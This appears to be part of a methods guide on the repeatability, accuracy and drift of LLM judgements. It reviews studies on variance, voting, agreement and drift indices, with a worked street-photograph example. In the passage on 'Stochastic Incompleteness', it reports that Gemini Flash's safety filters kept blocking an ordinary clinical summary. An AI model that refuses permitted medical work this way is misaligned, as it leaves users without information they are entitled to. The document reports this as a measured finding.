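Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, applied this to 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, paraphrased from Reddit discussions. They asked each model every question 30 times at temperature 1. They then rewrote each question in five ways that called for different styles of reasoning, such as comparing possible explanations or starting from a prior belief, and asked each version 30 times. This produced 5,400 answers in total.

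Repeatability averaged 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. These scores are cosine similarities, S, rescaled as (S + 1) / 2, so two unrelated texts score about 0.5. Before rescaling, the averages were 0.864 and 0.936.

Across the five rewritten versions of the question, the consistency scores were 0.962 for GPT-5 and 0.966 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5's score was higher than when the question stayed the same, a statistically significant difference, probably because of how the researchers compared versions. They averaged the 30 embeddings for each version, which removes most of the run-to-run variation, and then compared the averages. They acknowledge that this can inflate the score and warn against comparing it with scores from pairwise methods.

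If rewriting the questions had not affected GPT-5's answers, a rough calculation suggests that two averages of 30 answers each, with a typical pairwise cosine of 0.864 between answers, would have a cosine of about 0.995, or 0.997 on the rescaled axis. The observed value was lower, at 0.962, so the rewriting did change the answers.

The choice of embedding model also affects the repeatability scores. Dalla Pria and colleagues repeated the analysis with four embedding models and measured how well the four sets of scores for the 15 questions agreed. The ICC for the average of the four was 0.94 for GPT-5's answers but 0.71 for Gemini 3 Flash's.

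For both models, the question with the lowest score across versions was whether H5N1 can pass from one person to another. Text similarity can miss a change from yes to no, so for a question like this it would be more informative to extract the yes or no from each answer and compute how often pairs of answers agree.

### Powerline images

*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fuller tests of a model that judges images. Drones photograph powerlines, and a small neural network marks the pixels where it detects a line. The researchers gave the marked photograph to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o scored the quality of the marking from 1 to 5, stated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote an explanation. The researchers ran every image five times, both clean and with artificial weather or lighting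 effects at three levels of severity.

| Condition | Score agreement, all five runs | Confidence agreement, all five runs | ICC(1,1) of scores | Average drop in score from clean, by rising severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81% | 70% | 0.86 | – |
| Sun flare | 82% | 61% | 0.90 | 0.48, 0.56, 0.51 |
| Rain | 83% | 59% | 0.89 | 0.47, 0.58, 0.81 |
| Shadow | 80% | 54% | 0.88 | 0.63, 0.58, 0.56 |
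| Snow | 79% | 44% | 0.90 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.96 |
| Fog | 91% | 33% | 0.92 | 3.12, 3.14, 3.12 |

Fog produced the highest score agreement and the lowest confidence agreement. Hossain and colleagues explain that the network often failed to find any lines in fog, which left a nearly empty marking that was easy to score as bad every time. The scale probably also raised score agreement, because a drop of 3.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5 leaves an average of 1.9 at most, so the scores had little room to vary.

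The test counted any difference in confidence above one millionth as a disagreement, so a change from 0.90 to 0.91 would count as much as a change from 0.9 to 0.2. But the standard deviation of confidence also rose, from 0.009 on clean images to 0.088 in fog, so the extra variation was not limited to tiny differences.

A smaller problem is that the paper prints the formula for ICC(1,1) with variances where the mean squares belong. For the analyst's five photographs, that version would give 0.85 instead of 0.95. If the researchers computed their values this way, the true ICCs are somewhat higher than reported.

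The drops in score are harder to interpret. Hossain and colleagues conclude that they grew steadily with severity, but their results show this only for rain and snow. Under shadow the drop shrank as severity increased, and under sun flare and fog it peaked at the middle level. The researchers also added the weather before the network marked the lines, so GPT-4o received both a worse photograph and a different marking. A lower score may have been an accurate judgement of a worse marking. To isolate GPT-4o's response to poor visibility, they needed to degrade the photograph and leave the marking unchanged.

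### Choices about risk

Some newer models are much more repeatable than GPT-4o was in that study, at least on a simple task. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a gamble and a sure payment in a play currency. The gamble paid 20 units or nothing, with equal odds. The sure payment was one of eleven amounts from 5 to 15 units, and each model was offered each amount 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers used these choices to estimate each model's *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment at which it is indifferent between the two options.

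They measured repeatability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, so lower numbers mean steadier choices. It was 0.002 units for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. (The text of the paper describes Claude Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but by its own numbers it was the least stable.)

They also varied details that shouldn't matter, including the order of the options, the answer format and the wording, with 37 rephrasings and 31 added sentences. Switching between showing all eleven payments together and showing them one at a time shifted Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 units, and reversing the order of the options shifted it by 0.95. Neither change affected the other three models. The largest effect of any variation on those three was 0.185 units, when GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer in a different format.

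Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the steadier models were calculating the gamble's average value, which is 10 units. A model that does this will switch at the same point however the question is put. In line with this, the certainty equivalent for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which the paper counts as risk-neutral, and the models generally became steadier over the generations.

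Models can also give consistent answers without calculating the average payoff. In more realistic scenarios where a bad outcome would trigger a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, they were cautious and still gave nearly the same answer each time. Their answers varied more when the scenario didn't make clear which rule applied. Rating the upkeep of a street is probably closer to this last kind of task, so near-perfect repeatability on gambles is weak evidence that street ratings will be repeatable.

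### Splitting the variance

The ICC splits the variance of the grades into two parts, one for items and one for runs. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests with several raters or occasions, extends the split to any other condition the tester varies. Suppose the analyst uses N photographs and V wordings of the question, and repeats each combination R times. The variance of the overall average grade is then:

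Var = σ²_item / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_item×wording / (N V) + σ²_run / (N V R)

The first term reflects differences between photographs and belongs in the sum only if the analyst wants to draw conclusions about other photographs. The second covers wordings that raise or lower all the grades, and the third covers wordings that affect some photographs more than others. Repeating the calls reduces only the last term, because no other term contains R. For example, a wording that lowers every grade by half a point will do so in every run, so more runs won't remove that effect.

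With a single wording, the analyst's table gives σ²_run = MSW = 0.133 and σ²_item = (MSB − MSW) / 3 = 2.34. The ICC is σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_run). The average of five photographs graded once each has a standard error of 0.70 points as an estimate for the whole city. Grading each photograph three times lowers it to 0.69, and grading each infinitely often would lower it to 0.68. Grading ten photographs once each lowers it to 0.50.

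Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern on real data. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each, at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. Models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeats had little variation to average out. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the least steady one. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems.

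Adding items doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark under several wordings and temperatures. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score. Another 17% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and less than 0.5% came from differences between repeats. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats with the same number of judges cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

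These shares apply to an average over many items. Messing notes that the variation between repeats was large for individual items and became negligible only when divided by the number of ratings. An analyst estimating a district's average grade can therefore mostly ignore this variation, but it matters to a homeowner whose grant depends on the grade given to a single photograph.

The tester also needs repeats to estimate the components. With only one run, the tester can't tell whether a surprising grade comes from run-to-run variation or from a consistent effect of that photograph and wording together. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs for this reason, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three were enough.

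Repeating a test cannot reveal the effect of a condition that the tester never varied. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha of all 14 judges on MT-Bench, 0.992. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing, its verdict changed on 19% of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a lower alpha of 0.977, changed its verdict on 3.5%.

### How many runs

The standard error of a photograph's average grade is the photograph's within-item standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For photograph B it is 0.58 points with one run, 0.33 with three and 0.08 with 50. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) confirmed the square-root rule by scoring one image 5,000 times, and chose 50 runs because the standard error curve flattened there. But the curve flattens gradually, so the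 right number of runs depends on how precise the grade needs to be.

If the tester wants the most common label instead of an average, the number of runs needed depends on how close the item is to a tie. If the photograph gets a 4 with a probability of 73% and otherwise a 3, the majority of three runs will be a 4 in 82% of cases, and the majority of five in 87%. If the probability is 51%, three runs raise it only to 51.5%. For such an item, reporting a near tie is more useful than continuing to sample. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran LLM judges 50 times per question, found diminishing returns beyond about 20 runs.

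Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied how many runs are needed to measure a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. Larsen sent 876 such requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests got more than one label across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

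For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often fewer runs would have given the same label as the majority of all five:

| Temperature | One run | Three runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 100% |

Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures. The direction is convincing, but the percentages are too high because the reference label includes the runs being tested. As Larsen points out, this makes the last column 100% by construction. It also raises the other two columns by a smaller amount. If the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, a run drawn from the five will match their majority 69% of the time on average, whereas a new run would match it only 50% of the time.

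*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a similar mistake in its first analysis, which defined the number of runs needed as the point after which the running average stays close to the average of all the runs. The two averages are always equal at the last run, so the test could never fail.

Some of the flips in Larsen's study came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and not from the model under test. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with one request out of 643. Anyone who uses a second model to extract or label judgements can check for this by sending it the same text several times.

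A tester can avoid the overlap by using separate runs, for example ten to establish the reference label and another five to test how often one or three runs reproduce it.

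## Why a repeatable answer need not be accurate

Repeatability is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no answer key. Whether a repeatable answer is probably correct depends on how much of the model's error varies from run to run.

### Two models with 80% accuracy

Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability p, and its runs are independent. As with the tokens "4" and "3" earlier, two runs agree on being right or wrong with probability:

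p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Two models that are both 80% accurate can differ in repeatability. If the first has an 80% chance of being right on each item, two of its runs agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items. If the second is always right on 80% of items and always wrong on the rest, its runs agree on every item.

If a model's probability p of judging an item correctly has mean a and variance v across items, the expected agreement between two independent runs is 1 − 2a(1 − a) + 2v. For a model with 80% accuracy, this can be anything from 68% to 100%. Perfect agreement is compatible with any accuracy, including zero. Low agreement is more informative, because whenever an item flips between right and wrong, one of the two runs was wrong. If 20% of items flip, the average accuracy of the two runs can't be above 90%.

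The same arithmetic splits errors into *bias* and *variance*. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the error rate on an item is:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which averaging more runs does not reduce. The second is the variance between runs. The first model's 20% error rate consists of 4 percentage points of squared bias and 16 of variance, while the second model's is all squared bias. The probability of a flip, 2p(1 − p), is twice the variance, so repeating a test measures the variance but gives no information about the bias.

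Two runs can give different wrong answers. If each run is independently correct with probability p, and two wrong answers match with probability c, the runs give the same judgement with probability p² + (1 − p)²c.

### Same pass rate, different tasks

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short web tasks, such as filtering a table or dragging a slider. A program checked the final state of each page, so scoring added no variation. The researchers ran 278 of the tasks twice. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, passed 52.5% of them both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome.

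These percentages mean that the model passed 122 tasks in both runs, failed 108 in both, passed 24 only in the first and passed another 24 only in the second. As in Xin and colleagues' load test, the flips cancelled out in the average.

If the model had the same 52.5% chance of passing every task, its two runs would have agreed on only about 50% of them. They agreed on 82.7%, so the model must have been much more likely to pass some tasks than others. Half the flip rate (the share of tasks on which the two runs disagreed) estimates how much of the 47.5% failure rate comes from variance, which is 8.6 points. The other 38.9 points are bias, which more runs would not remove.

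In the other seven combinations of model and interface that the researchers ran twice, both runs had the same outcome on 86% to 98% of tasks. The tasks whose outcome changed were mostly medium or hard ones, and ones that involved dragging or sliders.

### Repeating the same mistake

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested whether vision-language models repeat the same wrong answer. Each image showed a spiral line with eight dots of different colours, and the model had to list the colours in order along the line. Tighter spirals made the task harder, but people still got 98.6% right on the tightest ones. Six models each saw 300 images, 100 at each of three levels of tightness, in three separate runs.

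| Model | Average accuracy | Kappa between runs (right or wrong) | Same wrong sequence when two runs both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 34% | 0.96 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32% | 0.89 | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 0.87 | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 0.78 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 0.65 | 56.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 0.64 | 41.7% |

The three models with the highest kappa were the three least accurate, partly because the researchers pooled easy and hard images. GLM-4.6V got 87% of the loosest spirals right and 1% of the tightest, so its runs would have agreed on most images even if its errors within each level of tightness had been random.

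The last column is better evidence of systematic error. Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so two random guesses would almost never match. But the models were not guessing at random. On the tightest spirals, most of them often jumped from the correct turn of the line to a dot on the neighbouring turn, and a model that makes the same jump twice may well produce the same wrong list. Hong and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely systematic. That conclusion fits GLM-4.6V better than Kimi K3 or GPT-5.4, each of which gave two different sequences in more than half of the cases where both its answers were wrong.

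Refusals can be just as repeatable. *Stochastic Incompleteness* (Laxman, 2026) had eight models summarise one heart-attack case 50 times each. Gemini Flash's responses were consistent but contained only 16% of the key clinical facts on average, because its safety filters kept blocking the summary. Laxman also found no significant correlation between consistency and accuracy across the eight models (r = −0.24) and concluded that the two are independent. Eight models are too few to establish independence, because a correlation in either direction would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant.

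### Consistent answers to exam questions

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (AAAI conference, 2026) asked open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times, then measured how often the consistent answers were correct.

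This rule is looser than the 99% consistency they equate it with. A model that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time would still pass on 74% of questions.

The table shows some of the study's results on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The first two models have 8 billion parameters, and the other two belong to the study's medium-sized group of 50 to 80 billion.

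| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Correct among those | Accuracy over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.3 | 99% | 71% | 70.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.0 | 98% | 71% | 67.9% |
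| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |

The medium-sized models were far more consistent, but this made their consistency a less useful guide to correctness. Mixtral was consistent on nearly every question and consistently wrong on 29% of them. Llama 3 8B was rarely consistent at temperature 1.0, but its consistent answers were nearly always right.

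Raising the temperature adds randomness, so a model's answers stay consistent only when it strongly prefers one option. Those strong preferences were usually correct on MMLU-Redux but often wrong on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with five options. At temperature 0.3, BioMistral-7B answered 75% of the MedQA questions consistently and got 34% of those right. At 1.0, it answered 35% consistently and got 20% of those right, the rate expected from guessing. One possible explanation is that the model prefers a particular answer letter, which could also keep its answers consistent at a high temperature.

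### What a majority vote can fix

A majority vote over several runs, which researchers call *self-consistency*, can correct errors that vary between runs but not errors that repeat on every run. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly on any run, a vote of three runs raises its accuracy to 90% and a vote of five raises it to 94%. If a model instead gets the same 80% of items right on every run and the rest wrong on every run, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%.

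Taking the majority answer from repeated runs can also reduce accuracy. If each run has a 40% chance of being right on a question with two options, the majority of five runs is right only 32% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general result for voters whose errors have shared causes. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that those causes push each voter's chance of being right below one half. When the voters are runs of one model, the item is a shared cause, so the limit is the share of items on which each run's chance of being right is below one half. That share is 0% for the first model and 20% for the second.

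*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested voting across five runs on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The table compares the first run with the vote. It lists the mistakes the vote corrected separately from the correct answers it lost, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends for methods that overrule a vote.

| Model | First run | Vote of five | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers lost |
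|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 99 | 48 |

Voting corrected 18 of the 28 mistakes GPT-5 made in its first run. Ku calls the stronger models' errors deterministic and the gains from voting negligible, but at most the ten remaining mistakes could be deterministic. The first run may have been unusually poor, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the same questions in a separate single run.

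With weaker models and harder questions, voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions yet still raise average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because Bahuguna counts any fall, however small. If a model is right on a question 5% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 5 points, while on a question where the correct answer leads with 40% of the runs, voting can raise it by 60.

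As that last case shows, with more than two options the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers less spread out. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, with and without a chain of reasoning but using the same weights, and measured c, how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond.

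Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote among eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors a single run made, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by various measures of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain vote.

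*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that variance made up more of the error on questions where models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini reasoned for longer. This need not contradict Althoubi's finding, because Althoubi compared the same problems with reasoning on and off, while long reasoning within one setting may be a sign that the question is hard.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Even if a vote doesn't improve an answer, the size of the majority might indicate how far to trust it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Members of a graduate course, 53 in all, collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition. Larger majorities tended to be correct more often for every combination of model, prompting method and benchmark, but the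 rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

GPT-4.1, the largest model, was the most consistent. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of the GPQA cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, reached the same level of agreement in 59% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 28% of those. The participants didn't record exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate. These models don't reason by default, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. Some of the apparent errors may also come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key.

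Part of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions.

A second model is a better check than another run of the same model, but it is not fully independent. On the 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as expected by chance. Ding found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weaker one with Claude Opus 4.7 that was not statistically significant. Similar training data or faults in the questions could explain this.

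Getting the same answer at several points in one chain of reasoning is even weaker evidence that the answer is accurate. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that successive checks share most of the same reasoning, so a mistake in it will probably make them all wrong.

A detector that relies on disagreement between answers cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature 0 and repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 random samples. Althoubi reports that, in that study, a detector that measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

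Agreement between runs is more useful for deciding how many runs to do than for judging accuracy. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers have converged. It used 60% fewer runs than always doing 50 and had the same error rate. Disagreement is a good reason to have a person review an item, but the tester still has to check some of the unanimous answers against correct ones. If a random sample of 50 unanimous answers contains no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate among all unanimous answers is below 6%.

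### Questions with no correct answer

When the tester doesn't have the correct answer, asking another model to judge may not help much. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier research in which LLM judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

Some questions may have no correct answer, such as which of two façades is more beautiful, or whether breaking a promise is worse than telling a lie. Repeatability can still be measured for these questions, even though accuracy and bias have no meaning. If a model prefers the same façade in 49 of 50 runs, it has a settled preference under that prompt. A majority vote over several runs would identify this preference more reliably than a single run, but wouldn't make the preference better.

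Testers often compare such judgements with people's instead. This measures agreement with a particular group, and how much agreement is desirable depends on what the model is for. Suppose 60% of residents prefer façade A. A model that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen resident 60% of the time. A model that picks A in 60% of runs will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The second model is less repeatable, but it is the better choice for simulating a survey because it reproduces the division of opinion, which the first model does not show.

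A test can also show that a judgement is badly founded without showing which judgement would be right. If a model prefers whichever façade comes first, its choice depends on order, which has nothing to do with beauty. Similarly, the moral preferences that reversed when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options depended on the labels, which have nothing to do with morality.

Repeatability can also matter for its own sake, because people expect equal treatment. Pinhanez and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that answers identical questions differently. Similarly, suppose two identical houses get a 3 and a 4 because of random sampling, and only a 3 qualifies for a repair grant. The owner who misses out has a fair complaint even if nobody can say which grade is right.

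## Computing a drift index from dated answers

Researchers use the word "drift" for several different things, and a measurement of one is a poor guide to the others.

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) uses "drift" to mean variation between runs, which can appear without any time passing. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of different texts by the number of runs, which gives a noise floor for wording but not for judgements. At temperature 0, the result was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, or about seven different texts in 30 runs, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both models, so nearly every run gave a new text.

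Other researchers use "drift" to mean a change within one long conversation. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied long coding sessions at several points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. An LLM judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The drift gap was the average score after filler text of the same length minus the average score after the real session. It was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. The gap was often present at the earliest point they measured, instead of growing as the session went on.

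*The Wording Effect* (2026) gives the word yet another meaning, a flip between right and wrong when the question is put differently.

The planning analyst needs to know how the model's judgements change between dates. Starting every run in a fresh session excludes the effect that ContextEcho measures, and repeating the runs lets the analyst subtract the variation that Nicholson measured. There is no standard formula for the index. *Agent Drift* (2026), for example, combines 12 measures of an AI agent's behaviour into one weighted index, with 30% of the weight on the consistency of its responses and 25% on its use of tools. An index for a single kind of judgement can be much simpler.

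### Fixed items, two dates

Suppose an analyst asks the model to label the buildings in each of 100 street photographs as good, fair or poor. The model labels every photograph once on each of five days in March, then once on each of five days in June, with the same files, wording and settings.

The analyst has to use the same photographs each time. If the analyst took new ones in June, a rise in "poor" labels might only mean that the streets had deteriorated. One of the formulas below, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that banks use it to check whether their current customers still resemble the ones they used to build a scoring model. The bank's model stays fixed while its customers change, which is the reverse of the analyst's problem.

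The prompt has to stay the same too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared models' scores up to 25 days apart, with two runs a day. For four model settings, the average difference after 25 days was between 0.46 and 0.62. Both runs on a given day used the same prompt, but the order of the items in it changed from day to day. The study attributes the jump between same-day and later comparisons to this reordering, so its same-day difference is too low to serve as a noise floor for the later comparisons. A better baseline would be the difference between neighbouring days, when the order had changed but the model probably had not.

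### Comparing the totals

In March, 70% of the analyst's labels are "good", 20% "fair" and 10% "poor". In June the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. The simplest distance between the two sets of shares is the *total variation distance*, where p_c is the share of label c in March and q_c its share in June:

TV = ½ Σ_c |q_c − p_c| = ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10

The total variation distance here is 0.10, so at least 10% of the labels must have changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend an equivalent figure, the overlap between the two distributions, because it is easy to explain to people without statistical training. The overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, which here is 0.90.

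The *population stability index* (PSI) multiplies each difference by the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

PSI = Σ_c (q_c − p_c) ln(q_c / p_c) = 0.0154 + 0.0112 + 0.0203 = 0.047

The logarithm gives more weight to changes in rare labels. The rise in "poor" from 10% to 15% adds more to the total than the fall in "good" from 70% to 60%, although it is half as large. The logarithm also makes the PSI infinite when a label is missing at one date, for example if the model refused no photographs in March and one in June.

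Neither formula uses the order of the labels, so a move from good to poor counts the same as a move from good to fair. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) says that monitoring tools usually replace PSI for continuous scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares at the two dates.

### Counting flips

A comparison of totals can miss changes that cancel out. If ten photographs go from good to fair and ten others go from fair to good, the totals are still 70%, 20% and 10%, so both distances are 0. The *flip rate* avoids this by comparing each photograph with itself:

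F = (number of items whose judgement differs between the dates) / N

| Change from March to June | Total variation | PSI | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 becomes 60/25/15 | 0.10 | 0.047 | At least 10% |
| Ten photographs go from good to fair, ten from fair to good | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| One "good" becomes a refusal | 0.01 | Infinite | 1% |

The 20 opposite flips are drift only if they persist. If the same 20 photographs keep their new labels in all five June runs, the model has changed how it judges them, even though the city's average is unchanged. If a different 20 photographs flip in each run, the flips are ordinary noise.

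Averaging over different kinds of question can also hide changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated a test it had first run in June, using a Claude model whose identifier Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of the model's bias towards "yes" or "no" had halved, another had not changed, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. The paper concludes that a single summary number can hide drift entirely. The analyst could guard against this by computing the index separately for, say, terraced houses and office blocks.

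### Subtracting the noise floor

Some of the flips between March and June would have happened on a single afternoon. To remove them, the analyst needs three disagreement rates. B is the share of mismatches among all pairs made up of one March run and one June run of the same photograph. W₁ is the share of mismatches among pairs of March runs, and W₂ is the same for June. The corrected index is:

D = B − (W₁ + W₂) / 2

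If labels disagree 15% of the time between the dates and 6% of the time within each date, D is 9 percentage points.

Subtracting the average of the two within-date rates is the right correction because of how disagreement arises. Suppose the model gives a photograph label c with probability p_c in March and q_c in June. Two runs from different dates disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_c q_c, two March runs with probability 1 − Σ p_c², and two June runs with probability 1 − Σ q_c². Putting these into the formula for D gives:

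D = ½ Σ_c (p_c − q_c)²

The expected value of D is therefore zero if the probabilities have not changed, and positive if they have. (An estimate from a few runs can come out slightly negative by chance.)

Because of the square, D is much more sensitive to a few complete reversals than to many small shifts. A photograph that always got "good" in March and always gets "fair" in June contributes 1 to the average. If the probability of "good" instead falls from 73% to 55%, and that of "fair" rises by the same amount, the photograph contributes only 0.03. An index of 9 points therefore doesn't mean that 9% of photographs changed. The same method works for numerical scores with the average absolute difference in place of the mismatch rate, but the result no longer has this exact interpretation.

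### Testing against chance

A *permutation test* estimates how often an index this large would arise if nothing had changed. In that case the labels "March" and "June" would be arbitrary, so the analyst shuffles them among the runs, recomputes the index, and repeats this several thousand times. If 1% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original index, the p-value is 0.01.

In the smallest cases, you can calculate the p-value by hand. Suppose a photograph gets "good" in three March runs and "fair" in three June runs. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to two dates with three runs each, and two of them put every "good" on one date and every "fair" on the other, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. If two photographs do this and no others vary, the p-value is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

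This calculation treats every run as independent, but runs on the same day may not be. Moving whole days between March and June is safer, but the number of days then limits how small the p-value can be. With three days in each month, it can't be below 10%, however much the model has changed. With four days the minimum is 2.9%, and with the analyst's five it is 0.8%.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checked a drift test by comparing models with themselves. Kaplan ran 40 versions and settings of two small models twice each, on 30 questions about self-interest in six wordings. Since nothing changed between the two runs, a 95% confidence interval for the difference should have excluded zero in about two of the 40 comparisons, and it did in exactly two.

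A report of no drift should also state how much drift the test could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for a test at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80%). This was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points in settings where the answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

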